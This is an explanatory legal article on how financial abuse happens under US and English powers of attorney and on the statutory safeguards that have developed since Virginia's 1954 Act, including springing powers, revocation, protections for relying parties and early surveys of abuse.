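# Financial abuse under powers of attorney and the safeguards built against it

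## What a power of attorney is, and how it came to outlast incapacity

A power of attorney is a written document in which one person authorises another to act on their behalf. People sign them for convenience, so that someone else can complete a house sale or pay the bills during a hospital stay, and as a precaution in case dementia or another condition leaves them unable to manage money. Only a durable power of attorney serves the second purpose, because it stays in force after its maker loses the ability to make decisions. Every US state now recognises durable powers, and England and Wales have had a version since an Act of 1985. The holder is usually a relative acting out of concern, but some holders take the maker's money, and lawmakers have spent decades looking for ways to stop them without making the arrangement slow, costly or public.

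### Three parties and a document

The person who grants the power is the principal (the "donor" in English law). The person who holds it is the attorney, called the "agent" in recent US statutes and the "attorney-in-fact" in older ones. The attorney need not be a lawyer and rarely is. Whatever the attorney signs within the scope of the power binds the principal as if the principal had signed it. The relying party is the bank, buyer or pension office that is shown the document and must decide whether to act on it. It had no part in choosing the attorney and may know nothing about the family.

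The attorney's authority can be very wide. NCCUSL's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) is a model statute for the US states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body of state-appointed lawyers. It lists what a general financial power covers, and a principal who uses its model form grants all of these powers by initialling a single line. The banking powers alone allow the attorney to withdraw money by cheque or electronic transfer, open and close accounts, empty a safe deposit box, and borrow against the principal's possessions. Other powers cover selling or mortgaging the principal's home, trading shares, drawing on a pension, filing tax returns and settling lawsuits. The attorney may also open the principal's post and receive the bank statements, so an attorney who steals can also be the person who receives the papers most likely to reveal the theft.

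Under the 2006 model, that general grant does not let the attorney make gifts, change a trust, or change who receives an account or insurance policy at the principal's death unless the document expressly allows it. If the document allows gifts, the default limit for each recipient is tied to the annual exclusion from federal gift tax.

In return, the attorney owes the principal a fiduciary duty, which means acting for the principal's benefit and not for private gain. *The Durable Power of Attorney's Place in the Family of Fiduciary Relationships* (Boxx, 2001) divides this into a duty of loyalty, which forbids exploiting the position, and a duty of care, which requires competence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held trustees to "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive". The instructions on the model form are plainer. The attorney must do what they know the principal reasonably expects or, if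 they don't know, what is in the principal's best interest. They must also act in good faith, stay within the authority given, avoid conflicts of interest, and keep a record of every receipt and payment. Under the District of Columbia's version, the D.C. Council's *Uniform Power of Attorney Amendment Act of 2022* (2022), the attorney need not disclose that record unless a court orders it or the principal, or someone on a short list, asks for it. An attorney who breaks these duties may have to pay damages, but only if someone discovers the breach.

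### Capacity, and why the old power failed

Mental capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. *Caring for the Elderly Under the Uniform Probate Code* (Effland, 1975), by a law professor who helped draft that code, gives the example of an old person who is alert on some days and confused on others. Such a person may be unable to manage investments from week to week but still able to make a valid will on a good day. Making a will requires understanding who one's family are and who should have the property. Judging a fluctuating market or a persuasive salesman's offer requires more. A mistaken will also does its maker no harm during life, whereas a mistaken gift can use up the money for next year's care. A statement that someone "has lost capacity" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the decision and the time.

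The common law of agency did not allow for such gradations. An attorney's authority ended when the principal became incapable. Boxx traces this rule to the assumptions that the attorney acts at the principal's direction and that the principal can end the arrangement at any time. A person with advanced dementia can neither give directions nor dismiss an attorney. The rule could therefore protect principals, since it stopped the attorney from spending their money once they could no longer intervene. But it also made the power of attorney useless for the event that most people feared. If a woman signed one at seventy in case she developed dementia, it would lapse when the dementia left her incapable.

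In practice, families and banks often ignored a person's incapacity. Effland quotes the estate-planning lawyer Rene Wormser, who told a panel that until a court declared someone incompetent, the New York banks "kind of close their eyes". Other families moved savings into joint accounts, or had a confused parent sign cheques that a friendly banker accepted. These arrangements gave the parent very little protection, and they worked only until someone questioned the parent's competence or the property grew too large to manage this way.

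The lawful route was guardianship. A relative hired a lawyer and petitioned a court, which often had to find the person insane or mentally incompetent before it could appoint a guardian. The guardian then served as an officer of the court and needed its approval before using most powers. Boxx cites an estimate that the proceeding cost at least $10,000 in 1972, not including the cost of running the guardianship. Families disliked the public finding, and an old person who could still follow the hearing might find it humiliating. The Uniform Probate Code offered a lighter procedure called conservatorship. Effland admired it but noted that it still meant paying for a lawyer, a hearing, a bond, the conservator's fee and the court accounts, and recommended planning ahead to avoid these costs.

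### From Virginia to every state

Virginia changed the rule first. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to provide for the continuation of certain agency powers* (1954), approved on 5 April, has a single section. It allowed the attorney to continue acting after the principal lost capacity if the document contained the words "shall not terminate on disability of the principal", or others to the same effect. The attorney's acts then bound the principal just as before. The one safeguard was that if a court later appointed a guardian, the attorney had to account to that guardian, who could revoke the power. If nobody asked for a guardian, no one could oversee the attorney in the principal's place.

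The first national proposal was much more limited. In 1964, after several studies had found that state laws offered few workable ways to manage the money of incapacitated adults, NCCUSL published a Model Special Power of Attorney for Small Property Interests Act. According to Boxx, the principal had to sign in front of a judge, who had to approve the document, and the drafters hoped the judge would know the principal personally. The document had to state the principal's income and property, and the principal had to file it with the court clerk. The model applied only to small estates. Only five states adopted it, mostly with property limits between $3,000 and $60,000, and the power lapsed if the principal's property exceeded the limit.

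Five years later, the Uniform Probate Code of 1969 followed Virginia's short form and dropped the judge, the filing and the cap. Its official comments give no reason, but Boxx points out that a separate committee wrote the Code and wanted to reduce court proceedings generally. The 1964 drafters had considered extending their scheme to property of any size, but wrote that this would require "extensive safeguards", whose expense would defeat the purpose. The 1969 Code made that extension without the safeguards. When the State Bar of California reviewed the Code in 1973, it suggested requiring at least a notary or a witness, to impress on principals how much they were handing over.

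NCCUSL, now called the Uniform Law Commission, describes the 1969 provision in *The Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006)* (2023) as an inexpensive method for people whose modest assets did not justify a trust before incapacity or a guardianship after it. Thirty-three states had some form of durable power by 1977 and all fifty by 1983; the District of Columbia followed in 1987. *The Durable Power of Attorney* (Schmitt and Hatfield, 1991) records that NCCUSL took the provisions from the Code, modified them and issued them separately in 1979 as the Uniform Durable Power of Attorney Act. States could then adopt the durable power without adopting a whole probate code.

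By then, both rich and poor people used the durable power of attorney, which had been meant for small estates. The default has since reversed as well. Virginia's 1954 Act required special words to make a power durable. Under the current section of the Code of Virginia, *Power of attorney is durable*, and under the 2006 model, a power outlasts incapacity unless it expressly says otherwise.

### What the principal gives up

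Under guardianship, a court was supposed to monitor the person holding the money. Under a durable power, the principal does this instead by reading statements, asking questions, and revoking the power if the answers are bad. When the principal loses capacity, which is the event the document was made for, the monitoring stops but the attorney's authority continues undiminished. Whitton (2007), the lawyer who drafted the 2006 model for NCCUSL, concedes in *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship* that US statutes generally do not provide "even theoretical monitoring" by anyone other than the principal.

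When Arizona considered the Probate Code in 1973, some legislators objected that durable powers would make fraud easier. Effland replied that no law stops a determined thief, that abuse also happens under court supervision, and that other relatives would be watching and would sue if necessary. Effland also argued that honesty, loyalty to parents and fear of discovery would keep most attorneys faithful, and that states with durable powers had reported no great increase in fraud. That last point was weak in 1975, because the states had little experience with durable powers and a theft from someone with dementia might never be discovered. The argument about relatives is better, but it doesn't hold for the people who most need protection. If an isolated widow's attorney is her only child, there are no siblings to notice abuse, and Boxx notes that even a state with formal supervision depends on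 somebody close enough to ask questions.

Whitton's defence of the trade is stronger. The court supervision that principals give up may be "more illusory than real", because many courts lack the money to read guardians' reports, and wards have lost their savings under guardianship too. Supervising every attorney would require a full inventory of the principal's property, at the principal's expense, and requiring reports once the principal loses capacity could force the court hearing that the power was meant to avoid. The principal also chose to trust this attorney while competent. These are good reasons not to turn every power into a guardianship, but they do not show that there should be no outside checking. England and Wales, for example, has required registration before use since 2007.

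### How the money goes

Withdrawing cash is the simplest method of abuse, because the general power covers it and the bank's record doesn't show where the money goes afterwards. Gifts to oneself are nearly as easy, whether as a transfer, a car or a "loan" that nobody expects to be repaid. *Addressing Power of Attorney Abuse* (Keilitz, Hannaford-Agor and Hann, 2013), a study for the US state courts, found that many disputes begin with a document that leaves it unclear whether the attorney may make gifts at all, or whether a gift matches those the principal used to make.

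An attorney can mix the principal's money with their own by paying the principal's pension into their own account or putting both names on one. After a year, nobody can tell whose money bought what. If a joint account carries a right of survivorship, the attorney may also keep the balance when the principal dies. The sale of a home involves the largest sum and can look proper, since an honest buyer may pay the full price. The attorney may then misuse the proceeds, or may instead sell the home cheaply to a relative. Borrowing against the home has a similar effect. Whitton cites a daughter who refinanced her parents' home and took their Social Security payments for her own needs.

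Changing the beneficiary of a life insurance policy or a pension doesn't reduce the principal's monthly income, but it deprives the people who would have inherited, and they may not find out until after the funeral. An attorney can also do harm by omission, collecting the principal's income but leaving the nursing home's bills unpaid, so that the principal falls into debt and may lose their place in the home. Many of these abuses also happen without a power of attorney. Relatives and carers use people's bank cards, divert their pensions and press them into signing deeds, and Whitton considers this wider problem much larger than the misuse of powers of attorney. Researchers only later began to measure the size of either problem, using surveys and case files.

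A list of methods is not enough to tell whether a given payment is abuse. Suppose a widow with dementia lives in a care home that charges $4,000 a month, and her son manages her money under a general power of attorney that does not mention gifts or pay. One month's bank statement shows her pension arriving, $800 withdrawn in cash, $4,000 transferred to his account, and no payment to the home.

The son may be a thief who spent the $4,800 on his own debts and left the home's invoices unopened in his kitchen. He may equally be muddled. Perhaps he paid the home from his own account when a direct debit failed, repaid himself the same sum, and used the cash for his mother's clothes, taxis and hairdresser without keeping a receipt. In that case she has lost nothing, though he has broken his duty to keep records. Or he may believe he is owed the money because he gave up a day's work every week to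 look after her affairs and she always said he would have the house. He may then mean to pay the home once the house is sold.

His sense of entitlement is the hardest to judge, partly because the law differs from place to place. Under the 2006 model, an attorney is entitled to reasonable pay unless the document rules it out, so part of the $4,000 might be lawful wages. In the District of Columbia, an individual attorney is entitled to expenses but not pay unless the document provides for it, so none of the money would be lawful wages. The money isn't valid as a gift under either rule if he made the gift himself, because the document gives him no authority to make one. However, if his mother understood the gift on the day and chose to make it, she was entitled to do so, and he didn't need a power of attorney to receive it.

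Whitton reports a proposal from the law professor Carolyn Dessin to define financial abuse as misuse of a person's assets without consent, which would leave room for real generosity and family support. That is fairer to families than treating every benefit to a relative as suspect. But the widow can no longer say what she agreed to, so an investigator has to work from what she wrote, said and gave away while she still could. The investigator could quickly check the care home's ledger to see whether the son had paid, but he may be the only person who remembers whether she promised him the money.

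## Since the 1970s: proving that a power has started or has ended

Suppose the widow's bank had questioned the $4,000 transfer and asked her son for his power of attorney. The document would have shown what she decided on the day she signed it, but not whether she had since revoked the power or, if his authority depended on her losing capacity, whether it had begun. The proof would be in a doctor's letter, a deed of revocation or a death certificate, which the bank may never see.

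In England, the *Powers of Attorney Act 1971* protected people who dealt with an attorney without knowing that the principal had revoked the power. The American model law of 1979 upheld an attorney's acts after the principal's death if the attorney acted in good faith and did not know of the death.

### Starting a springing power

A springing power takes effect only when a stated event happens, usually the principal's incapacity. Until then, the attorney may hold a signed document but has no authority. A principal who never loses capacity therefore gives up neither control nor privacy. The drawback is that somebody has to prove that the event has happened, often to a bank that knows nothing about the principal's health.

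Under section 109 of the 2006 model Act (reproduced with its drafters' comments by the Alaska Bar Association), a power takes effect on signing unless the document says otherwise. A principal who wants a springing power, which starts only after a specified event, can name one or more people to determine in writing that the event has occurred. The principal might name a doctor, a relative or even the attorney. Choosing the attorney adds little protection, because the person who will control the money then decides when that control begins.

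If the principal named nobody to decide, or the named person is unable or unwilling to do so, section 109 provides a substitute. A physician can certify that an impairment has left the principal unable to manage property, and states may let a licensed psychologist do so too. The D.C. Council allowed only physicians to certify an impairment. The Act's definition of incapacity also covers a principal who is missing, detained or unable to return from abroad, and in those cases a lawyer, a judge or a suitable government official certifies the incapacity. None of this requires a court hearing. But the substitute is available only if nobody has yet made a determination, so relatives who dislike the named person's answer can't use it to get a second opinion.

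Medical privacy can keep a power from taking effect, because the attorney may need the principal's health records to activate it but has no authority to obtain them until it is active. Section 109 therefore gives the person whom the principal chose to determine incapacity the status of "personal representative" under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. That person can then see the records and speak to the doctors. The section gives no such access to an attorney whom the principal did not choose for that task.

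A doctor may also decline to certify, or never write the letter. In *Marcy Doolin v. David L. Owen* (2025), the Kentucky Court of Appeals considered a power that Linda Owen Miller had signed in 2015, which was to take effect "only upon my disability as confirmed by my personal physician in writing". On 6 December 2017, a man named Kang used it to create a trust with Marcy Doolin as beneficiary. The next day, a court entered a judgment that Miller was disabled. Miller died in 2022, and Doolin asked the courts to uphold the trust against the objections of Miller's brother, who was administering her estate.

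Doolin produced a scan report from September 2017, a doctor's report from the disability proceedings and, just before a hearing, seven pages of records from Miller's personal physician, Francis Weinstock. The trial court accepted that the two reports tended to show Miller was disabled when Kang created the trust. But Weinstock had not confirmed the disability in writing beforehand, so the court held that the power had never started and the trust was void from the beginning. The appeal judges agreed.

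Doolin complained that this put form over substance. The courts' answer is defensible, because Miller had chosen which doctor would decide when her agent could control her money, and other doctors' opinions did not meet that condition. The result still shows how easily such a condition can fail. *Agents Amending Trusts* (2026), by the trust company Greenleaf Trust, treats the case as a warning against naming one treating physician as the only trigger. Miller also appears to have signed a power in 2016 without the strict condition, but Kang had acted under the earlier one. Section 109's provision for a substitute physician might not have saved the trust either, since nothing in the opinion shows that Weinstock was unable or unwilling to certify.

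Fluctuating capacity is harder to draft for. A certificate describes the principal on one date, and someone whose condition varies from day to day could be capable again by the time the bank reads it. Section 109 has a procedure for starting a power but none for suspending it when the principal recovers. Any delay in getting the certificate also leaves bills unpaid. A power that depends on mental incapacity doesn't help people who need assistance but never meet the test. Whitton cites the law professor Marshall Kapp's example of a housebound person who can't get to the bank or post cheques but still makes rational financial decisions.

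A bank that receives a certificate must still decide whether it satisfies the wording of the document, which was the question the parties disputed in Kentucky. The model Act lets the bank ask the attorney to certify the facts under penalty of perjury, and then rely on the answer without investigating. This helps the bank more than the principal, because an attorney who is willing to steal may also be willing to sign a false certificate.

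### The argument over immediate effect

The drafters of the 2006 Act made powers take effect immediately by default because they thought anyone fit to act under a springing power "should be trustworthy enough to hold an immediate power". Whitton finds it ironic that a principal would withhold authority while still able to supervise the attorney, then grant it once supervision is impossible. On this view, a principal who is uneasy about granting authority immediately should choose someone else.

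Whitton's practical argument is better. With an immediate power, the principal and attorney can make decisions together while the principal is still well. The attorney learns what the principal wants, and the principal can see whether the attorney is competent and pick another if not. If the principal declines gradually, the attorney can take over one task at a time, with no formal finding of incapacity. Some people instead sign a power and never tell the attorney, who may be unavailable or unwilling when the time comes.

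Odom, McDonald and Underwood set out the opposing case in *Financial Powers of Attorney* (2016). Critics of powers that take effect immediately argue that they make fraud easier, because an attorney cannot misuse authority that has not yet begun. Many principals never lose capacity, so an immediate power can expose them to years of unnecessary risk. In their reply, the drafters assume that an attorney's trustworthiness will not change, but a son who was solvent when his mother signed may have gambling debts eight years later.

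But a springing power protects the principal only in the years when she is best able to protect herself. Once she can no longer read a bank statement, the attorney has the same authority as under an immediate power. The critics are right about a principal who has capacity but never looks at her accounts. If she does look at them, the trial period is probably worth more than the delay. When Whitton wrote in 2007, no national system tracked financial exploitation, so neither side could show which kind of power led to more theft.

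Odom and colleagues describe a compromise in which the principal signs an immediate power but has someone, often a lawyer, hold it until a chosen time or event. The bank then sees an ordinary immediate power and needs no medical certificate. Somebody still has to judge when the time has come, but does so privately. If the lawyer has retired and nobody can find the document, the attorney can't act.

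Before drafting the Act, Whitton surveyed lawyers. According to the drafters' note in *LD 1404*, a Maine bill to enact the model, 371 surveys came back from 44 jurisdictions. Sixty-one per cent of the lawyers said their clients preferred immediate powers, 23% said springing powers, and 16% saw no trend. Yet 89% wanted the law to allow springing powers, and over 70% wanted it to include a way to confirm that the triggering event had happened. The figures on client preferences are lawyers' impressions, and they leave out people who filled in a form without a lawyer.

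Florida took the drafters' reasoning further than they did, and appears to be the only state that has stopped allowing new springing powers. Its current statute, The Florida Senate's *Powers of Attorney and Similar Instruments* (2024), makes a power signed since 1 October 2011 ineffective if it is to start at a future date or on a future event, except for military powers that start on deployment. Older springing powers remain usable, but the attorney must deliver a sworn statement from the principal's primary physician, who must be licensed in Florida. The ban may also affect people who move to the state, because Florida law determines whether any power used there is effective, wherever the principal signed it.

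### How a power ends

A principal who has capacity can revoke a power at any time. The model Act prescribes no form of revocation, while Florida requires a signed document. In England and Wales, the government guidance *When a lasting power of attorney ends* provides wording for a deed of revocation. The principal signs the deed in front of a witness and sends it, with the original lasting power of attorney (LPA), to the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG), which keeps the register.

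Under the model Act, signing a new power does not revoke an earlier one unless the new document expressly says so. The drafters wanted to prevent accidental revocation. A principal with a general attorney might appoint a second person just to complete a house sale in another state, and would not expect this to dismiss the first. But a mother who believes she has replaced her son with her daughter may now have two attorneys. In England, 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report October 2025 Property and Affairs* (2025) discusses the related difficulty of principals who have made several LPAs covering the same matters, and notes that the OPG has issued no guidance on the complications.

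The principal's death ends the power in both countries, but their rules on other events differ. Under the model Act, a spouse's authority ends when either spouse files for divorce, annulment or legal separation. In England and Wales, it ends only with the divorce or annulment. The document can override either rule. The explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* confirm that in England the bankruptcy of either the principal or the attorney also ends financial powers under an LPA. The model Act does not list bankruptcy, although it is one of the few public signs that an attorney needs money.

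The effect of court proceedings on a power also varies. The 1979 American model law let a court-appointed guardian revoke the power as the principal could have. To respect the principal's choice, the 2006 version keeps the attorney's authority in place unless the court itself limits, suspends or ends it. In Florida, by contrast, a court's finding of incapacity ends the power unless the court preserves some of it. Starting the incapacity case suspends the authority of any attorney who isn't a close relative, while suspending a close relative's authority takes a separate sworn motion.

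None of these events changes the document itself. Under the model Act, a photocopy or emailed copy has the same effect as the original, which lets an attorney deal with several institutions at once, and a power does not lapse with age. A dismissed attorney may therefore still hold convincing copies, and sending the original to the OPG does not retrieve them. Odom and colleagues note that US powers mostly go unrecorded outside property transactions, so third parties struggle to know which ones are valid. The District of Columbia has a partial remedy. A principal can revoke a recorded power over real property by recording the revocation, where a careful buyer will find it.

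A register stays current only if people report changes. In its *Public Guardian practice note notification of death*, the Office of the Public Guardian asks people to report the death of a principal or an attorney by email, telephone or letter. A power that ended with the principal's death can remain on the register until somebody reports the death.

### A withdrawal two days after revocation

England and the United States protect people who rely on a power of attorney without knowing that it has ended, though the two countries define knowledge differently. If the relying party had to bear the loss whenever a power turned out to have ended, banks and buyers would have good reason to refuse every power of attorney.

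Section 5 of the 1971 Act protects both the attorney and the relying party. An attorney who did not know of the revocation is not liable merely because the power had ended. If the relying party did not know either, the transaction is as valid in its favour as if the power were still in force. Knowing of an event that ends a power counts as knowing that the power has ended, so a bank that has heard of the principal's death cannot claim that it did not know the power had ended.

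Suppose a woman in England signs a deed on Monday revoking the lasting power of attorney (LPA) she gave her son. On Wednesday he shows her bank an old copy and withdraws £20,000, which he keeps.

If she had told the bank about the revocation on Tuesday, section 5 would not protect it. The bank would have known that the son had no authority, and would ordinarily have to put the £20,000 back into her account and try to recover it from him. If the bank did not know, the withdrawal stands and she bears the loss. She can sue her son, but that is worth little if he has spent the money. He would be liable even if he too was unaware of the revocation, because section 5 excuses him only for acting under a power that had ended, and taking her money for himself would have been wrong even if the power had still been in force.

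The case is hardest if the bank could have checked the register. Protection under section 5 depends on what the bank knew, not on what it ought to have found out, so a bank that simply failed to look would probably keep its protection. Its position would be weaker if it had deliberately avoided looking, and section 5 does not settle any separate complaint that the bank ran her account carelessly. In this example, a check might not have helped, because on Wednesday the deed could still have been in the post and the LPA still on the register. Telling the bank directly would have protected her better than revoking the power and waiting for the register to be updated, although the steps in the official guidance do not include it.

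The outcome is much the same under the American model, and its drafters stated it more openly. Ending a power has no effect on anyone who acts in good faith without "actual knowledge" that it has ended. Good faith requires only honesty, and a relying party need not investigate. Under the Act, a company has actual knowledge only if the employee handling the transaction does. If the woman's letter had reached the bank's head office on Tuesday but the cashier on Wednesday knew nothing about it, the bank would have had no actual knowledge.

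Florida defines knowledge more widely, to include facts that a person has reason to know from the circumstances. It also treats a company as knowing what the responsible employee would have learned if the company had reasonable routines for passing on important information. Under that test, a bank that left her letter in a tray could lose its protection. Neither section 5 nor its counterpart in the 2005 Act specifies whose knowledge within a bank counts.

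In their comments on the 2006 Act, the drafters acknowledge that it places the risk of an invalid power on the principal. They reason that powers of attorney can replace guardianship only if people are willing to accept them. In Whitton's survey, 63% of lawyers reported occasional difficulty in getting a power accepted and 17% reported frequent difficulty. States can also penalise a bank that refuses a valid power. The drafters' reasoning is persuasive for somebody buying one house from a stranger, but less so for a bank, which handles such documents constantly and could share a revocation notice among its branches far more easily than a person with dementia could write to each of them. Florida's rule gives banks a reason to share these notices without requiring them to investigate every attorney.

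### Powers that were never valid

A power may also turn out never to have legally existed. Wills & Trusts Law Reports' *The Public Guardian v RI & ors* (2022) reports the case of RD, a man with a learning disability who had signed an LPA in 2009. After hearing from his family and a doctor, Poole J concluded that RD had lacked the capacity to make it. A bank shown the LPA before then could not have told this from the document.

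Section 14 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* applies when the Office of the Public Guardian has registered a document as a lasting power of attorney (LPA) but no LPA was created. A transaction with the attorney is still valid in the other party's favour unless that party knew that no LPA had been created, or knew of circumstances that would have ended one. The attorney is protected on the same terms. The Act also protects people who relied on a registered but invalid enduring power of attorney, the older English form.

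Both English Acts also protect later buyers. If an attorney sells a house to a man who then sells it to a family, the family could hardly prove what he knew when he bought it. For a registered LPA that was never valid, the law conclusively presumes in the family's favour that the first sale was good if it was completed within 12 months of registration. The same presumption applies if the first buyer makes a statutory declaration, before the family's purchase or within three months after it, that he had no reason to doubt the attorney's authority. For a power that the principal had revoked, the 12 months run from the date the power came into operation, and the declaration need only state that the first buyer did not know of the revocation.

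The model Act even lets a person rely on a power of attorney with a forged signature, provided the document appears to have been notarised and the person accepts it honestly. Someone who never granted a power can therefore suffer a loss under one.

### When the principal may lack capacity to revoke

A person must have mental capacity to revoke a power of attorney, and people make these powers for a stage of life when their capacity is likely to be in doubt. A mother who accuses her son of stealing may be right, or the accusation may be a symptom of her illness. If she can no longer understand what revoking the power involves, signing a deed of revocation does not end it.

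An English court considered this in SAD and ACD v SED. SED had bipolar disorder and, according to Kings Chambers' *Francesca P Gardner in the first post Mental Capacity Act 2005 case*, made her LPA to protect her property during hypomanic phases. Wills & Trusts Law Reports' *SAD & anr v SED* (2018) records that she appointed her mother and two daughters in April 2014. In September 2015 she signed a deed of revocation prepared by a solicitor she had not used before. The OPG cancelled the registration, and the daughters went to court, arguing that she had been unwell again.

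According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the judge thought a principal needs to understand four things to revoke an LPA: who the attorneys are, what authority they have, why it is necessary or expedient to end that authority, and the foreseeable consequences of ending it. The judge also warned against setting the test too high. Making an LPA raises different questions, so a person might be able to do one and not the other. The expert evidence was that SED lacked capacity. Even so, Law Journals reports that the judge decided restoring the LPA would not be in her best interests, revoked it and appointed a company as her deputy, so SED did not regain control of her property.

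The cancellation in that case shows that a register can also omit a power that is still valid. If a principal lacked capacity when she signed the deed revoking the power, her attorneys may still have authority in law.

If the principal can't revoke the power, the Court of Protection can sometimes do it. A 2024 judgment published by The National Archives sets out the test in section 22 of the 2005 Act. The principal must lack the capacity to revoke, and the attorney must have exceeded the authority given or acted against the principal's best interests, or be proposing to do so. Distrust alone does not meet that test. Under the American model Act, relatives can ask a court to review the attorney's conduct, but the court must dismiss their request if the principal asks it to, unless it finds that the principal lacks the capacity to revoke. This rule respects a capable person's choice of attorney,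 but it also gives a dishonest attorney a reason to persuade a confused parent to ask for the dismissal.

Assessing capacity takes time, and money can disappear in the meantime. In Counsel's *Re YW*, the only evidence was a court visitor's report, which was inconclusive about whether the principal could revoke her LPA. The court wanted an assessment by a Special Visitor, a doctor with relevant expertise, before deciding whether to revoke the LPA. Until it received that assessment, the court suspended the attorneys and appointed the principal's daughter as interim deputy to manage her money.

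## 1990 to 2006: early reports of abuse and the US Uniform Power of Attorney Act

The case for adding safeguards depends heavily on how often attorneys steal, but lawmakers in Britain and the United States had very little evidence about this in the 1990s.

### Early evidence in Britain

British researchers were slow to study financial abuse. According to Dalley, Gilhooly and colleagues in *Financial Abuse of People Lacking Mental Capacity* (2017), concern about abuse began with children in the 1960s and reached older people in the 1980s, when most attention was on violence. Yet Ogg and Bennett's 1992 household survey found as many reports of financial abuse of older people as of physical abuse. In a 1996 exploratory study of financial abuse and dementia, Langan and Means remarked that there was little English research on the topic.

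*Financial Abuse of the Elderly in Domestic Settings* (Hafemeister, 2003), citing Langan and Means, suggests that researchers often left financial abuse out of wider studies, or handled it poorly, because they had no agreed definition of it. An exploratory study could describe financial abuse, but it could not show how common it was among people with dementia, let alone how much of it involved a power of attorney.

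In its 1995 report on mental incapacity, the Law Commission of England and Wales proposed replacing the enduring power of attorney with a "continuing" power that could cover health and welfare as well as money. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 grew out of that work. As a legal review, the report could identify gaps in the rules, but it did not measure how much attorneys were taking.

In the early 2000s the Public Guardianship Office, the OPG's predecessor, opened its files to researchers. Brown and colleagues (2005) used them to look for patterns in financially abusive behaviour. Such files can show how abuse happened in the cases the office handled, but they omit thefts that nobody noticed and can't show what proportion of attorneys were dishonest.

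### What American lawyers had seen

American articles of the period were more alarming. Mirry Hwang and Hans Lapping both used "license to steal" in titles published in 1996, and *Business Week* used the phrase again in 2006. Whitton cites several of the cases circulating at the time, including one in which a maid used a power of attorney to move several thousand dollars of her employer's money into her own account. Such cases show how badly a principal can be hurt, but not how often it happens. Whitton quotes the law professor Lawrence Frolik's warning, made about guardianship, that individual horror stories "do not add up to a sound policy argument".

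National statistics gave little indication of how common abuse under powers of attorney was. Hafemeister reports that financial abuse made up about 12% of substantiated elder abuse in the United States, but that figure includes many methods besides powers of attorney. The main national study estimated that about five incidents went unreported for every one the authorities learned of.

In 1994 the American Bar Association's section for property and probate lawyers sent a questionnaire to 2,242 members, of whom 854 replied. *Survey Results* (English and Wolff, 1996) reports that 40% knew of at least one durable power of attorney that had been misused. Of the powers they had drafted or otherwise knew of, 62% of respondents estimated that 1% or fewer had been misused, and 91% estimated 5% or fewer. In a 1995 survey of the American College of Trust and Estate Counsel, 32% knew of any abuse, and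 most of those could cite only one or two instances.

Even these low percentages could mean serious losses, and they are uncertain. Most cases of misuse that English and Wolff heard about were transfers of the principal's assets, which took half of the assets on average. If 1% of the 500 powers a lawyer had drafted were misused, five clients would be affected. The lawyer might not know about any of them, because a power is often first used years after it is drafted. Some respondents admitted that their estimates relied on press reports or hearsay. Many also thought misuse was worse among people who had bought a form from a stationer without taking advice, but a survey of lawyers could not test this.

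English and Wolff considered their figures on guardians more important. Thirty-nine per cent of respondents knew of abuse by a court-appointed guardian or conservator, almost the same share as knew of abuse under a power of attorney. They concluded that regulating powers of attorney would do little good because a schemer could exploit a guardianship or a joint bank account instead. The comparison shows that court supervision had not prevented theft. But guardians were supposed to report to a court, so their thefts may have been easier to discover, and the similar percentages do not establish that abuse was equally common.

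### Boxx's question and the drafters' survey

In her 2001 article, Boxx cited the College's survey and called abuse "an admittedly rare occurrence". She then turned to the duties of attorneys. Everyone agreed that an attorney was a fiduciary, but nobody had settled what kind. A guardian can ask the court for directions and a trustee can read the terms of the trust, but an attorney whose principal has lost capacity can do neither. Boxx called such attorneys "uniquely directionless". She argued that clear duties should partly replace the supervision the principal could no longer provide. They would also protect honest attorneys, who faced growing penalties for abuse without knowing exactly what the law required. Her argument was a legal one, and she gave no evidence that attorneys who knew their duties would steal less.

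Meanwhile, state laws were diverging. Whitton (2003), in *Crossing State Lines with Durable Powers*, found that only 13 states still had the 1979 uniform Act unchanged, while 20 had added many detailed provisions or replaced it. Nineteen states addressed the attorney's standard of care, some just by calling the attorney a fiduciary and others by listing duties. Some statutes set no penalties, while others provided for triple damages or disinheritance. Some states required express permission for gifts and others inferred it from broad wording, so the same document could allow an attorney to give away money in one state but not in another.

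The survey of 371 lawyers that preceded the 2006 Act was meant mainly to find out whether lawyers really disagreed or just lacked a detailed model. More than 70% wanted a default standard of duty, express authority for gifts, and both safeguards and remedies against abuse. They were less consistent about loyalty. Given three possible standards, 63% chose the strict one that applies to trustees, but 84% also wanted the law to say that an attorney is not liable merely for benefiting from a transaction. Fifty-three per cent of respondents had encountered fewer than five incidents of abuse. Like its predecessors, however, the survey was a weak measure of abuse, because it was sent to bar associations, specialist lawyers and email lists, and not to principals or the attorneys acting for them.

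### Duties a principal can waive

The Act made powers durable by default because its drafters assumed that most principals wanted protection against guardianship. The principal can change some of the Act's rules on the attorney's duties.

Under the Act, three duties are mandatory. The attorney must follow the principal's known expectations or, if these are unknown, act in the principal's best interest; act in good faith; and stay within the authority granted. The other duties, including loyalty, care and record-keeping, apply unless the document changes them. Two of these are specific to powers of attorney. The attorney must cooperate with whoever makes the principal's health-care decisions, and try to preserve any estate plan the attorney knows about, if that is consistent with the principal's best interest. These duties start only when the attorney accepts the role, which can happen simply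 by using the power.

The Act relaxes the older rule that an agent must act solely for the principal's benefit. For example, if a daughter uses her mother's money to repair the roof of a house they own jointly, section 114 does not make her liable merely because she also benefits, provided she acted with care and in her mother's best interest. NCCUSL justified the change by pointing out that most agents are relatives, who often share property with the principal or expect to inherit. The change is sensible because a strict ban would prohibit many ordinary family transactions, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest relative to defend self-serving ones.

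A principal can also excuse the attorney from liability for breaches, except those involving dishonesty, an improper motive or reckless indifference. Whitton defends this for quarrelsome families, where no one may agree to serve if every mistake could lead to a lawsuit. The principal then bears any losses caused by an honest but careless attorney.

### Who may go to court

Under Section 116, the principal or the attorney can ask a court to interpret the document or review the attorney's conduct. So can a guardian, a health-care decision-maker, the principal's spouse, parents and descendants, people who expect to inherit, and beneficiaries under a policy or trust. The same right extends to a government agency responsible for the principal's welfare, carers, anyone else who shows sufficient interest in the principal's welfare, and any person asked to accept the power, such as a bank.

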